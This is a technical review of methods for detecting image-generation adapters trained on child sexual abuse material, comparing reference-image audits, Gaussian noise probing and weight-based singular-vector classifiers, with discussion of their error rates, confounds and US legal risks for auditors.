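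It is also unclear which images the hotline should use. PAIA assumes that a small set of examples can represent a concept, such as one person or the cast of one cartoon. CSAM covers many children, acts and settings. An adapter trained on images of one victim might become much better at removing noise from pictures of that child but hardly better with pictures of other children. The hotline might then have to compare each upload with many reference sets. At 54 seconds per set, 100 sets would take an hour and a half for one adapter, in addition to the time for the baseline.

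Using lawful reference images would avoid the legal problem, but would not show whether an adapter's training pictures combined children with adult content. Ordinary pictures of children could show that an adapter has learned to draw children, which is true of many harmless adapters. Separate tests for children and for adult content would find adapters that had learned both, but an adapter could have learned each from different pictures.

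### Other methods that stop before the picture is finished

Little other work tests finished adapters in this way. Kale and colleagues mention one other audit that takes place before denoising ends, *Detect-and-Guide* by Li and colleagues (2025), but it is mainly a safeguard for generation. It looks for unsafe content while a model is responding to a prompt and steers the result away from it. This can help a company that runs its own image service, but it is less useful to a platform that has to judge a file before users download it and run it on their own computers.

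A proposal from the University of Bristol is closer to what platforms need. In *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026) aim to detect, without generating any images, whether someone fine-tuned a model on illegal ones. They assume the uploader may have disguised the prompts, and suggest combining several signals, including the model's parameters and the trajectories it follows, so that a weakness in one method need not make the whole audit fail. They call the framework promising but leave controlled experiments to future work, so it has no error rates to compare with PAIA's.

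## Can an adapter be judged by how the model responds to random noise?

PAIA needs pictures of the subject it looks for, so most people cannot lawfully use it to find CSAM adapters. Gaussian probing works without pictures: Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn start a model from random noise with the adapter attached, record what happens in its inner layers, and have a simple classifier judge the adapter from that record. The classifier has to learn from adapters with known training data, so somebody with legal authority still has to supply examples trained on CSAM. After the classifier is trained, an auditor can use it to check new uploads without reference images.

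### How the method works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw m arrays of random Gaussian numbers, each the size of a latent.
2. Attach the adapter to its base model and run T steps of denoising on each array, without writing a prompt.
3. At every step, record the activations at one or more chosen layers.
4. Average the activations over the steps, and then over the noise samples.
5. Give the resulting list of numbers to a linear classifier, which bases its prediction on a weighted total.

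Let H^(t)(Δ; ν) stand for the activations at step t when the model starts from the noise sample ν with the adapter Δ attached. The average over the steps is

H̄(Δ; ν) = (1/T) · Σ H^(t)(Δ; ν), summed over t = 1 to T

and the summary of the adapter is the average over all the noise samples:

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) · Σ H̄(Δ; ν_j), summed over j = 1 to m

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and an auditor uses two noise samples and two steps. The first sample gives (0.2, 1.0) and then (0.4, 0.6), which average to (0.3, 0.8). The second gives (0.5, 0.4) and then (0.7, 0.8), which average to (0.6, 0.6). The summary is the average of those two results, (0.45, 0.7). A classifier for cats might have learned to take four times the first number minus twice the second, and to predict "cats" for any total above zero. Here the total is 0.4, so it predicts "cats".

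In the experiments, T was 30 and m was usually 512 or 1,024. With 1,024 samples, evaluating one adapter takes 30,720 passes through the denoising network, about as much work as denoising 1,024 pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues call the method scalable because the passes can run in parallel and the summary's length doesn't depend on the adapter's rank, but they publish no timings. Zewe describes the method as relatively inexpensive, which is surely true compared with paying people to look at pictures. But a platform with 200,000 new adapters a month would need about 200 million denoising runs a month with 1,024 samples per adapter.

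Every adapter gets the same noise samples, and the rule for removing noise adds no randomness, so differences between two summaries should come from the adapters. To check whether the choice of samples matters, the researchers averaged the activations over different subsets of the samples. Classifiers trained on these averages could not tell the subsets apart.

The random error in such an average shrinks with the square root of m. Four samples halve the error of a single sample, and 1,024 samples reduce it to 1/32. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that Φ approaches the model's true average response as m grows, and that a suitable classifier eventually makes no mistakes if there is a clear gap between the true averages of harmful and harmless adapters. The proof is a standard use of the law of large numbers. It assumes the gap, and only experiments can show whether the gap exists.

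An auditor also has to choose which layers to record. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the researchers started with the middle of the U-Net and added other layers. FLUX has no such middle, so they took one layer from each third of the transformer, for both the text and the image inputs. Combining several layers worked better than using the best single one. They tried four ways of combining the layers' predictions, from averaging them to training another classifier on them, and found only marginal differences.

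### Why noise should reveal what an adapter learned

The method depends on activations carrying information about the subject of a picture. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite Kwon, Jeong and Uh, who found that a diffusion model's inner activations organise high-level concepts consistently from one denoising step to the next, and that changing the activations could change attributes of the finished picture. If fine-tuning on cats makes a model more likely to produce cats, that tendency should be visible in the activations before there is any picture.

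A linear approximation makes this more precise. When the adapter's weight changes are small, its effect on the activations is roughly

H^(t)(Δ; ν) − H^(t)(0; ν) ≈ J_t · vec(Δ)

where H^(t)(0; ν) is the base model's response, vec(Δ) is all the weight changes written as one long column, and J_t is a table of sensitivities. Each entry in J_t gives the amount by which one activation moves when one weight changes slightly.

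For example, suppose an activation has sensitivities of 2, 0 and −1 to three weights, and the adapter changes those weights by 0.03, 0.5 and 0.02. The activation moves by 0.06 + 0 − 0.02 = 0.04. The change of 0.5 is by far the largest in the file but has no effect on this activation. A method based on raw weights would treat it as very important, while probing mostly detects changes that affect what the model computes.

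Probing records the real activations, so it still works when an adapter is too strong for the approximation to hold. The approximation is meant to explain why a simple classifier might be enough. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that a low-rank adapter can shift the activations only within a locally low-dimensional space, which should make the classes easier to separate. This is a reason to try a linear classifier first, but a fairly weak one, because a rank-8 change to a single 1,000 by 1,000 matrix still leaves almost 16,000 numbers free to vary, and different adapters move the activations in different directions.

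A diffusion model starts every picture from random noise, so an auditor who uses noise as the input doesn't have to guess what users will type. The noise also doesn't depend on how the adapter was trained. The model's responses can still reflect that training, because a heavily trained adapter often moves the activations further than a lightly trained one. The researchers therefore had to test whether this affected the results.

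Other researchers who study networks through their responses start with random inputs and adjust them to make the classifier as accurate as possible. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against this for legal reasons, and they advise others to be cautious about such methods too. Inputs optimised to reveal a CSAM adapter might also make it produce CSAM, and a prosecutor might treat the search for them as intent to generate it. Avoiding optimised inputs may make the evaluation less accurate, but it is hard to measure by how much.

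### The controlled study

Suriyakumar and colleagues first tested the method on lawful material, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. They trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult sexual images. The ordinary images came from seven public collections (they write six but list seven) and include everyday photographs, landscapes, fashion and paintings. The adult images came from three collections, after Thorn's detection software had removed suspected CSAM. The researchers planned to delete the adult images and the adapters trained on them after publication, so anyone repeating the study would have to train new adapters.

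They chose each adapter's training settings at random, so that the classifier could not succeed by recognising the settings one group of makers usually chose. The rank varied from 4 to 256, and the numbers of training images and training steps each varied from 1 to 1,000. Some adapters changed the denoising network, some the text encoder, and some both.

For comparison, the researchers built a raw-weight classifier that never runs the model. For every layer, a program multiplies the adapter's weight changes by a fixed table of random numbers. This compresses each layer's changes to 256 numbers while roughly preserving how much adapters differ from one another. An adapter that changes 200 layers becomes a list of 51,200 numbers, and the classifier learns from these lists.

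In ordinary cross-validation, where the program trains on four-fifths of the adapters and tests on the rest, both methods were almost perfect on all three base models. Suriyakumar and colleagues regard this as an upper limit on performance, because they had removed most of the complications of real uploads.

The result is a little surprising because the number of training steps was chosen at random from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. If each number was equally likely, about a quarter of the adapters had only one step, which would rarely change a model's pictures noticeably. Both methods apparently detect very faint traces of the training images. That is useful in a test of specialisation, but it makes a positive result weak evidence of what an adapter can draw.

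On Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes of the U-Net missed every adapter that changed only the text encoder, so the researchers also recorded activations in the text encoder. Using both sets of activations raised recall by 28 percentage points and AUROC by 0.067 over the better of the two alone. We would expect a gain of that size if about a third of the adapters changed only the text encoder. The gains on SDXL and FLUX were smaller.

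In a harder test, the researchers trained each classifier without one of the ordinary collections and one of the adult ones, then tested it on adapters from those two. A classifier that had only learned to recognise particular collections should do badly. Both methods did well, but raw weights did better than probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. Probing did better only on SDXL.

### Did the classifiers recognise the content or the collection?

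Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that classifiers using raw weights scored higher because they picked up on differences between the image collections other than sexual content. To check, they trained classifiers on pairs of collections to tell which of the two an adapter came from. A classifier that responds only to sexual content should have an AUROC near 0.5, which is chance level, when both collections are everyday photographs, and should do well when one is ordinary and the other is adult. A classifier that responds to lighting, resolution or other peculiarities of a collection should do well on every pair.

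| Base model | Better on collections held back from training | What the paired test found for probing |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Raw weights | Near guessing within a class, high between classes |
| SDXL | Probing | Recognises some collections as well as content |
| FLUX.1-dev | Raw weights | Near guessing within a class, high between classes |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, raw weights could separate collections even within the same class, while probing mostly could not. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that probing relies on content, and that raw weights would lose their advantage if the collections' peculiarities changed.

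The evidence supports only part of this. The paired test shows that the raw weights contain information about the collection, but not whether the adult-content classifier used it. A classifier can't recognise a collection it has never encountered, so information about the training collections doesn't directly explain good results on collections left out of training. The three adult collections might share a technical quirk that the ordinary ones lack, but the paired test doesn't show this. The good results may simply mean that raw weights also contain a good deal of information about content.

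The SDXL results weaken the argument further. SDXL is the only base model on which probing recognised the collections, and also the only one on which probing did better on unseen collections. If recognising collections were such a handicap, we would expect probing to do worse on them.

It is also unclear whether a good method should fail to separate two ordinary collections, since one consists of paintings and another of photographs, and these differ in content as well as source. Near-chance results within a class may mean that probing detects only large differences in subject, at least when each collection mixes many subjects. This may matter little for a detector of one kind of harmful content.

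### Adapters from Civitai

Real uploads are messier than laboratory adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues collected SDXL adapters from Civitai and sorted them into ordinary and adult using uploaders' descriptions, user reports and an image classifier run on the sample pictures. They report 493 ordinary and 525 adult adapters, which add up to 1,018, but they give the total as 1,118.

Both methods again did about equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.92, compared with nearly 1 in the controlled study. Some of the apparent errors probably come from wrong labels, because uploaders often mislabel their files and a few sample pictures don't always show what an adapter is for.

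The raw-weight classifier relied partly on incidental traces of training. When the researchers removed these traces, its AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832 (± 0.095), while the AUROC for probing did not fall (0.924 before, 0.943 after). This is better evidence for probing than the paired test because it shows a raw-weight classifier relying on the wrong signal, but it covers only one base model and one kind of trace.

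### Adapters that specialise in CSAM

The last study used adapters trained to produce CSAM. The researchers did not make or possess them. Organisations with legal authority kept the files, and the paper deliberately omits the organisations' identities and how they obtained and verified the adapters. The roughly 1,000 comparison adapters came from Civitai.

A linear classifier labeled each adapter as ordinary, adult or CSAM. The researchers ran five rounds of training and testing, so that each adapter was tested once by a classifier that had not been trained on it, and averaged the results.

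| Base model | CSAM adapters | Noise samples per adapter | CSAM adapters detected | Ordinary adapters flagged as CSAM | Adult adapters flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | All | Under 1% | About 2–4% |
| SDXL | 34 | 512 | All | Under 1% | About 2–4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4 | All | 4.21% | 1.90% |

Gaussian probing detected all 126 CSAM adapters. The appendix repeats this result, but the abstract that Suriyakumar and colleagues published with the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gives no rates. The main text gives exact false positive rates only for FLUX. A caption gives a range of 2–4% for adult adapters but does not match the rates to base models.

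Zewe writes that the method identified CSAM adapters with "100 percent accuracy". That figure is the recall, so it leaves out the harmless adapters that the classifier also flagged. On FLUX, the classifier would flag 421 of every 10,000 ordinary uploads. Suriyakumar and colleagues more carefully treat the results as evidence that the classes are separable in their data, and they don't claim near-perfect detection on a working platform. With as few as 18 positive cases, the true recall could also be somewhat below 100%.

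Raw weights did much worse at telling CSAM adapters from ordinary or adult ones, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.87. The researchers attribute this to the classifier learning accidental details, which is easy when it has a very long list of numbers for each adapter and only a few dozen positive examples. This is plausible, and it would mean that the failure is partly due to how they compressed the weights. A shorter summary of the same file might do better.

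#### What the false alarms may mean

Suriyakumar and colleagues believe the ordinary adapters flagged as CSAM are real errors. They are less sure about the flagged adult adapters, because some adult adapters on Civitai may have been trained on CSAM without anyone noticing. If so, the true false positive rate would be lower than the rate in the table. This is difficult to check because nobody outside law enforcement is allowed to generate images to find out.

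On FLUX, the classifier flagged ordinary adapters, such as those for landscapes or watercolours, more than twice as often as adult ones. This is odd because adult adapters should be easier to confuse with CSAM, as they were on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

One possible cause is the small number of noise samples. Suriyakumar and colleagues used only four because FLUX is a large model and because the security rules around the CSAM adapters limited how much computing they could do. An average over four samples is noisy, but every adapter gets the same four, so much of the error is shared and has less effect on the results. Another possibility is that the flagged ordinary adapters depict children. The researchers don't break down the errors by subject, so we can't use the table to distinguish between these explanations.

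Results for adapters trained on lawful pictures of children would be especially useful. If few of the comparison adapters depicted children, a classifier could separate CSAM adapters from most of Civitai's ordinary and adult uploads just by detecting that they depict children. It would then catch every CSAM adapter in the study but also flag a grandparent's adapter trained on family photographs.

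Experiments at the UK AI Security Institute suggest that this is a realistic concern. Africa and colleagues rebuilt Gaussian probing and tested it on harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used 1,024 noise samples, 30 steps and an empty prompt, and recorded activations only from the middle of the U-Net. In one test, probing distinguished adapters trained on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.967. The activations therefore carry a clear signal of apparent age, even when there is no sexual content.

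In the same experiments, probing also worked for subjects other than sexual content. It reached an AUROC of 0.986 across seven categories, including faces, birds, scenes and textures. When it had to assign each adapter to a single category, its accuracy averaged about 82% over the categories, compared with 14% for guessing. It was worse at distinguishing adapters trained on different genera of animals, with an AUROC of 0.860. The method may be able to do better than these figures, since Suriyakumar and colleagues got better results by combining several layers.

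#### Where the activations came from

The researchers varied the training settings in the controlled study, but they could not do this for the CSAM adapters, which also came from different sources than the Civitai adapters. If a small group of people made most of the CSAM adapters, the classifier might have learned that group's habits along with the content.

The adapters may also have been run on different computers. The CSAM adapters never left the authorised organisations, while the others could run anywhere. Programs that store numbers at low precision give slightly different results on different machines. Suriyakumar and colleagues dismiss this because they say the rounding errors are unrelated to an adapter's class, but that is true only if every class ran on the same mix of machines, and they don't report whether it did. Their test with different subsets of noise samples doesn't fully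 rule out the problem because it didn't vary the hardware. The differences are probably too small to explain a perfect score, and running a few hundred ordinary adapters on the organisations' machines would show whether they are.

### Does a run that nobody decodes count as generation?

Suriyakumar and colleagues present Gaussian probing as a way to evaluate a model without generating anything, but their public and technical descriptions differ slightly. In Zewe's article, Suriyakumar says that they "never run the model all the way to the end". In the paper, however, the model goes through all T denoising steps, and the summary includes activations from the last one. Africa and colleagues also write that probing needs "a full denoising trajectory per adapter".

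Both descriptions can be correct if "the end" means the decoder, which the researchers never run. The program may also stop partway through the network on the last step, because the appendix describes passes that go only as far as the layers being recorded. Stopping there would make little difference to what is in the computer's memory, because the program has to complete 29 steps before the thirtieth, and by then the latent contains little noise.

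A program doesn't even need to get that far to have something close to a finished latent. Rearranging the rule by which diffusion models mix images with noise gives

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

where x_t is the current latent, ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise in it, and x̂_0 is the resulting estimate of the clean latent. The deterministic solvers for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL calculate this estimate at every step as part of their normal work. In the early steps it is a blur. In the late steps it is nearly the finished picture in compressed form.

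In the CSAM study, 52 adapters went through 512 runs each and 74 went through four each, about 27,000 runs in all. Nobody knows what the latents would have shown if decoded, and decoding them would be illegal for nearly everyone. Without a prompt, many might have produced something incoherent or harmless. But the method works because an adapter pulls the model towards its subject even when the input is only noise, so it would be rash to assume that none would have depicted abuse.

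#### Applying the American definition

The U.S. Code's *§ 2256. Definitions for chapter* defines a visual depiction to include stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", and section 1466A in the U.S. Code (2010) uses the same phrase. An auditor who has the base model also has its decoder, which can turn a nearly clean latent into an image, so the latent is "capable of conversion" in the ordinary sense of the words.

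The fact that a latent looks like meaningless numbers until a program decodes it offers little legal protection. The same is true of a JPEG file, which stores a compressed description of a picture. Both statutes also cover undeveloped film, which nobody can view until it is treated with chemicals, and a prosecutor could argue that decoding a latent is like developing film.

The auditor's best reply is that the latents are not "stored", because during probing each one stays in working memory for only a fraction of a second before the next replaces it. Congress added stored computer data to section 2256 in 1996, and in 2008 it added transmitted data, "whether or not stored in a permanent format". The 2008 wording applies only to transmitted data, such as a video stream that the viewer never saves. An auditor could argue that Congress would not have needed that wording if data that vanishes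 at once already counted as stored. A prosecutor could answer that working memory is electronic storage too, and that an auditor who rents a distant server may be transmitting data anyway.

Both sides have a reasonable case, and the law's wording alone doesn't decide between them. The law's purpose favours the auditor, because it aims to keep abuse material out of circulation and nobody can see the latent or pass it on. Prosecutors seem unlikely to charge a platform that was screening uploads in good faith. Still, a company's lawyers may hesitate to approve millions of runs on that expectation.

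The numbers that an auditor keeps are much safer. They are activations averaged over hundreds of noise samples and 30 steps, and no decoder could recover a picture from them. If the auditor stores only this final summary and the program overwrites each latent immediately, little that could fit the definition remains afterwards, so the legal risk lies in what exists while the program is running.

#### The auditor's knowledge

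The offences punish only people who act knowingly. A platform that probes every upload doesn't know which adapters are harmful, and most of its latents would decode into landscapes and cartoon characters. The organisation that supplies the training examples is at greater legal risk because it runs adapters that it knows specialise in CSAM, so it needs clear legal authority. A hotline's permission to hold CSAM would not be enough if an undecoded run counts as generation.

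Suriyakumar and colleagues state that they never generated or attempted to generate CSAM, and that everyone handled the adapters lawfully. If the organisations involved included the police, the tests would have been lawful on either reading of the statute. A platform in a different legal position can't assume the same tests would be lawful for it.

Some states make exceptions for testing. Tech Policy Press reports that Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but a state exemption does not protect testers from federal charges. Pfefferkorn's proposed federal safe harbour for red teaming could also cover probing if Congress wrote it to include latents that a program deletes without decoding.

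A technical change might reduce the risk sooner. An auditor could stop after the first few steps, when the latent is still mostly noise and any estimate of the finished picture is blurry. Diffusion models settle the subject and layout of a picture early, so those steps may contain much of the useful signal. Suriyakumar and colleagues don't report testing how accuracy depends on the number of steps, but this would be easy to test on harmless adapters. If ten steps work nearly as well as 30, the method would also need only a third of the computation.

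## Can an adapter be judged from its weights alone?

An adapter file contains every change that training made to the base model's weights, so in principle an auditor could work out what the adapter learned without running the model. This would avoid the legal question about Gaussian probing, because a program that only reads the file never creates a latent. It would also take much less computation. This is difficult because the file is a long list of unlabelled numbers, and two adapters for the same subject can contain very different numbers.

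Africa and colleagues reduce each layer of an adapter to a single direction and train a simple classifier on those directions. Earlier researchers had inferred a lot from adapter weights, although some of their results may have had little to do with the training images.

### Earlier attempts

Adapters for the same artist tend to have similar weights. Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024), in *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, trained 30 adapters for each of 140 artists and 25 architectural styles, nearly all on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They put the entries of each adapter's B and A matrices into one list of about six million numbers, then shortened the lists with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the lists vary most. About 150 numbers per adapter were enough for the artists.

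A clustering program then grouped the adapters without knowing which artist each belonged to. On a scale where 0 means the groups match the artists no better than chance and 100% means a perfect match, adapters not used in the PCA scored 96.5%. The best of six image-recognition methods, which used the artworks themselves, scored 89.0%. The weights also reflected some art history, since adapters for Rubens ended up close to those for his pupil Van Dyck.

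However, Liu and colleagues' adapters all had the same rank and almost the same training. Africa and colleagues applied the method unchanged to their own adapters, which had the same rank but varied in other settings, and it reached an AUROC of only 0.673. The subjects also differed, so the training settings may not explain the whole drop.

Duszenko and Bielak (2025) tried a wider range of subjects in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*. They published up to 100,000 adapters in ten classes, such as dogs, cats, cars and fruit, and trained classifiers to identify an adapter's class from its weights. With 1,000 adapters, a classifier that used every weight was right 15.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With 50,000 adapters, it was right 93.3% of the time. But a classifier that used only the best layer reached 97% with 1,000 adapters,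 so when examples are scarce, including most of the weights apparently makes classification less accurate.

Classification worked best using a cross-attention layer, where the prompt enters the network. Using most self-attention layers, which don't receive the prompt, it was little better than guessing. The training prompts may partly explain this difference. Each consisted of "a photo of", a code word and the name of the class, so all the dog adapters had processed the word "dog" and the cat adapters had not. A classifier could have succeeded by finding traces of the word, regardless of what the pictures showed.

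Another result suggests a shortcut. With 50,000 adapters, a classifier given only the mean, spread, median, minimum and maximum of each adapter's weights was right 93.2% of the time. Those five statistics can hardly describe what a cat looks like, so the classes probably differed in some simpler way.

Duszenko and Bielak also ran a small test on harmful content. They trained 80 adapters on sexually explicit anime and manga images and 80 on neutral subjects, and their best classifier was right 98.12% of the time. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because each test used only 32 adapters and the researchers used the evaluation results to choose the best layer. In addition, the neutral images were photographs, so the classifier may have learned to tell drawings from photographs. A fairer test would have compared explicit drawings with innocent ones.

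### Many files for the same adapter

Listing the entries of B and A has a basic flaw. An adapter's effect depends only on the product BA, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Doubling every entry in B and halving every entry in A changes the whole file but leaves the adapter's effect the same. More generally, for any r by r matrix G that has an inverse,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by training adapters on faces with particular features and having several networks predict those features from the weights. Three ordinary networks that took B and A directly as input had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.61, little or no better than guessing. A network that first converted each adapter to a standard form reached 0.896, and 0.737 on adapters for birds, which were harder. Duszenko and Bielak largely avoided the problem because their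 adapters had rank 1, where G is a single number and can only rescale the two matrices.

The standard form comes from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

ΔW is the adapter's change to one weight matrix. It can be split into parts, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. For an input x, each part adds u to the output, multiplied by σ and by how far x points along v. All the directions have length 1. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, so u₁ (also written u1) is the update's main output direction, formally called the leading left singular vector.

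Two files with the same product BA have the same decomposition, apart from the choice of signs and cases where two parts are equally strong.

#### A worked example

Let w = (3, 4) and a = (1, 2). Multiplying each entry of w by each entry of a gives an update with two rows:

ΔW = waᵀ = (3, 6) over (4, 8)

An input of (1, 0) produces (3, 4). An input of (1, 1) produces (9, 12), which points the same way and is three times as long. An input of (2, −1) produces (0, 0). The output always lies along (3, 4), whose length is 5, so u1 is (0.6, 0.8). The input direction is a divided by its length, or about (0.45, 0.89), and the strength is 5 × √5, or about 11.2.

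Making the update ten times stronger changes the rows to (30, 60) and (40, 80) and raises the strength to about 112, but u1 is still (0.6, 0.8). u1 also stays the same if the update responds to a different input, such as a = (5, −1), which makes the rows (15, −3) and (20, −4). u1 changes only if w changes direction.

The direction (−0.6, −0.8) is equally correct, because reversing the signs of both u₁ and v₁ leaves their product unchanged. A program that compares adapters therefore has to choose the signs consistently.

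### Why the output side should carry the subject

An adapter for a particular cat has to respond to some cue in the prompt and then push the picture towards that cat. Africa and colleagues describe this with a simplified update,

ΔW = γwaᵀ

where a is the cue, w is the direction that the update adds to the layer's output, and γ is its strength. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 they read the value matrices of the cross-attention layers. These matrices take in the encoded prompt and put out the values that the network mixes into the latent. Two people who train adapters on the same cat may choose different trigger words, but both adapters have to add something cat-like to the picture. The output direction should therefore say more about the subject than the input direction does.

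Training tends to produce updates of roughly this shape. Each step changes a weight matrix by a small multiple of gxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and g depends on how the layer's output should change to reduce the error. If all the training pictures show the same cat, the values of g should be fairly similar across steps. Many steps then add up to roughly one shared output direction multiplied by a mixture of inputs.

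The way a LoRA starts out also favours the output side. If B begins as all zeros and A as random numbers A₀, then only B changes at the first step, and the update becomes

B₁A₀ = −ηw(A₀ᵀA₀a)ᵀ

where η is the step size. The random matrix A₀ distorts the cue a but leaves w alone. Two adapters with different random starting values can therefore have different input directions and still agree on the output direction.

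This argument gives a reason to expect the method to work but does not prove it will, because it assumes the simplest kind of training, in which every weight uses the same step size. Africa and colleagues used the optimisers Adam and AdamW, which adjust the step for each weight separately and can turn the update away from w.

The argument also assumes that one direction dominates. If the main part of an update has strength τ and everything else has strength ρ, the angle θ between u1 and the intended direction satisfies

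sin θ ≤ ρ / (τ − ρ)

provided that ρ is smaller than τ. With τ = 10 and ρ = 1, the angle is at most about six degrees. With ρ = 5 the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. An adapter that has learned several unrelated subjects may have no single direction that describes it.

Studies of other kinds of networks give the idea some support. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that the leading singular vectors of the difference between a language model's weights before and after fine-tuning correspond to newly learned behaviour. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, on photographs of flowers. The leading singular vectors of the weight change corresponded to concepts such as "alpine flowers". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) treats the left singular vectors as directions in a layer's output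 and the right ones as directions in its input.

### The method step by step

To judge an adapter, a program does the following:

1. Find the layers that the method reads, and take the matrices B and A for each.
2. Compute the leading output direction u1 of each product BA.
3. Make the signs consistent, so that the directions from different adapters can be compared.
4. Join the directions into one list and give it to a classifier.

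The program can decompose the full product without writing it out. It splits B into a matrix with perpendicular columns and a small r by r matrix, does the same for A, and decomposes only the product of the two small matrices. For a rank-8 update to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, that last product is only 8 by 8. Han and colleagues prove that the result is exact.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 suitable cross-attention matrices, whose directions contain 12,480 numbers in total. SDXL has 70, which give 83,200 numbers. For FLUX.1-schnell, a faster relative of FLUX.1-dev, Africa and colleagues read 19 attention blocks and got 58,368 numbers. Each base model needs its own classifier because the number of values and their meanings differ between models.

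All of this runs on an ordinary processor, without the many passes through the denoising network that Gaussian probing requires.

Some adapters don't change the attention layers. In Africa and colleagues' survey of one platform, about a fifth of the adapters whose structure they could identify changed only the feed-forward and projection layers. The same method seems to work on those layers. In a small test with 120 adapters and four kinds of subject, a classifier using them had an AUROC of 0.998, the same as one using cross-attention. A platform would need to train this additional classifier.

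### What the directions revealed

Africa and colleagues trained 957 harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on one subject. Of these, 300 were for faces of different ages, 300 for genera of animals, 100 each for birds, scenes and objects, 47 for textures, and 10 for land cover seen from above. They varied the rank, learning rate, optimiser and captions at random, then tested a classifier by cross-validation.

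The classifier's AUROC, which measures how reliably it ranks adapters in a category above all the others, averaged 0.976 over the seven categories. The lowest result was 0.945, for birds. Land cover scored 1.000, but with only ten adapters that means little. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the AUROC fell to 0.50, which is chance level, so the testing procedure did not produce the high score.

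The classifier did less well when it had to name one category for each adapter. Its accuracy, averaged over the categories, was 76%, compared with 14% for guessing. It mostly confused subjects that look alike, such as birds, scenes and textures. A classifier can make many such errors and still have a high AUROC, because a bird adapter can score higher for birds than most other adapters do, yet score slightly higher for scenes than for birds.

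The researchers also tried other summaries of the same layers:

| What the classifier reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Three strongest output directions | 0.985 |
| Strongest output direction (u1) | 0.979 |
| Eight largest strengths per layer | 0.959 |
| Average of each row of the update | 0.872 |
| Overall size of each layer's update | 0.850 |
| Strongest input direction | 0.822 |

The theory predicts the gap between the output and input directions. Using both scored 0.977, so the input direction added nothing useful. One output direction per layer worked almost as well as three, although that may be because each adapter had only one subject.

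The eight largest strengths reached 0.959 with only 128 numbers per adapter and no directions. The categories therefore also differed in how strongly training had changed the weights, despite the random settings. Africa and colleagues conclude that the direction of an update identifies the subject and its magnitude does not, but the table supports a weaker claim. This doesn't undermine the result for u1, which always has length 1 and so can't reveal the size of an update. The high score from strengths alone suggests that subjects were fairly easy to tell apart in this collection.

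The method needs few examples. Its AUROC was about 0.87 with three adapters per category and levelled off near 0.97 with 80. This matters because adapters known to specialise in CSAM are scarce, and the raw-weight classifier of Suriyakumar and colleagues did badly with few examples. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, u1 is a much shorter list of numbers and might work better with few examples, but Africa and colleagues used only harmless adapters.

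#### Apparent age

The test closest to child safety used the 300 face adapters, which the researchers trained on computer-generated faces of children, youths and adults. A classifier using u1 could tell the three groups apart with an AUROC of 0.993. All the faces came from one collection, so the classifier could not succeed just by recognising the pictures' source, as it could have in the seven-category test.

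Results on the other base models were similar. For age, the AUROC was 0.987 on SDXL and 0.978 on FLUX.1-schnell. For the seven categories, it was 0.997 and 1.000.

### Comparison with Gaussian probing

Africa and colleagues compared u1 with their version of Gaussian probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters:

| Test | u1 | Gaussian probing | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, youth and adult faces | 0.993 | 0.967 | not reported |
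| Genera of animals | 0.987 | 0.860 | not reported |
| Seven categories | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.993–0.995 |

In the seven-category test, u1 did better on age, animal genera, objects and land cover, while probing did better on birds, scenes and textures. The figures for probing and for the combination come from 860 adapters that the researchers analysed with both methods. On those 860, u1 scored 0.975, so the smaller set makes no real difference to the comparison.

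Combining the methods helped more than the AUROC suggests. On the same 860 adapters, average accuracy in naming the category was 74% for u1, 82% for probing, and 88–90% for the combinations. One combination averaged the two classifiers' probabilities. Another used whichever classifier was more confident about a given adapter, which was u1 about half the time. Both did better than using the stronger method for each category, which suggests that the two methods often make different mistakes.

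The comparison is somewhat unfair to probing, because Africa and colleagues read u1 from 16 layers throughout the network but recorded activations in only one place. So we can't conclude that weights are the better source of information about age. Still, the result shows that a method that never runs the model can compete with one that runs it thousands of times.

### Subject, recipe or source?

A classifier could score well for the wrong reasons, and Africa and colleagues tested three of them.

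The researchers tried to predict three training settings from u1. The AUROCs were 0.51 for rank, 0.55 for learning rate and 0.43 for optimiser, all close to guessing. On the same adapters, they identified the subject from u1 with an AUROC of 0.95.

Traces of the training captions could also reveal the subject, as they may have done for Duszenko and Bielak. Africa and colleagues trained further adapters with randomised captions and still identified the subject with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.99 for real captions. This is good evidence that u1 reflects the pictures.

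In the seven-category test, each category came from a different image collection, so a classifier might have learned to recognise the collections rather than the categories. The researchers checked this using bird adapters from two sources, a collection of many species and a genus of woodpeckers from a wildlife collection. They trained a detector on bird adapters from one source and tested it on those from the other. The harmless comparison adapters included butterflies from the wildlife collection, so recognising that collection would not have been enough.

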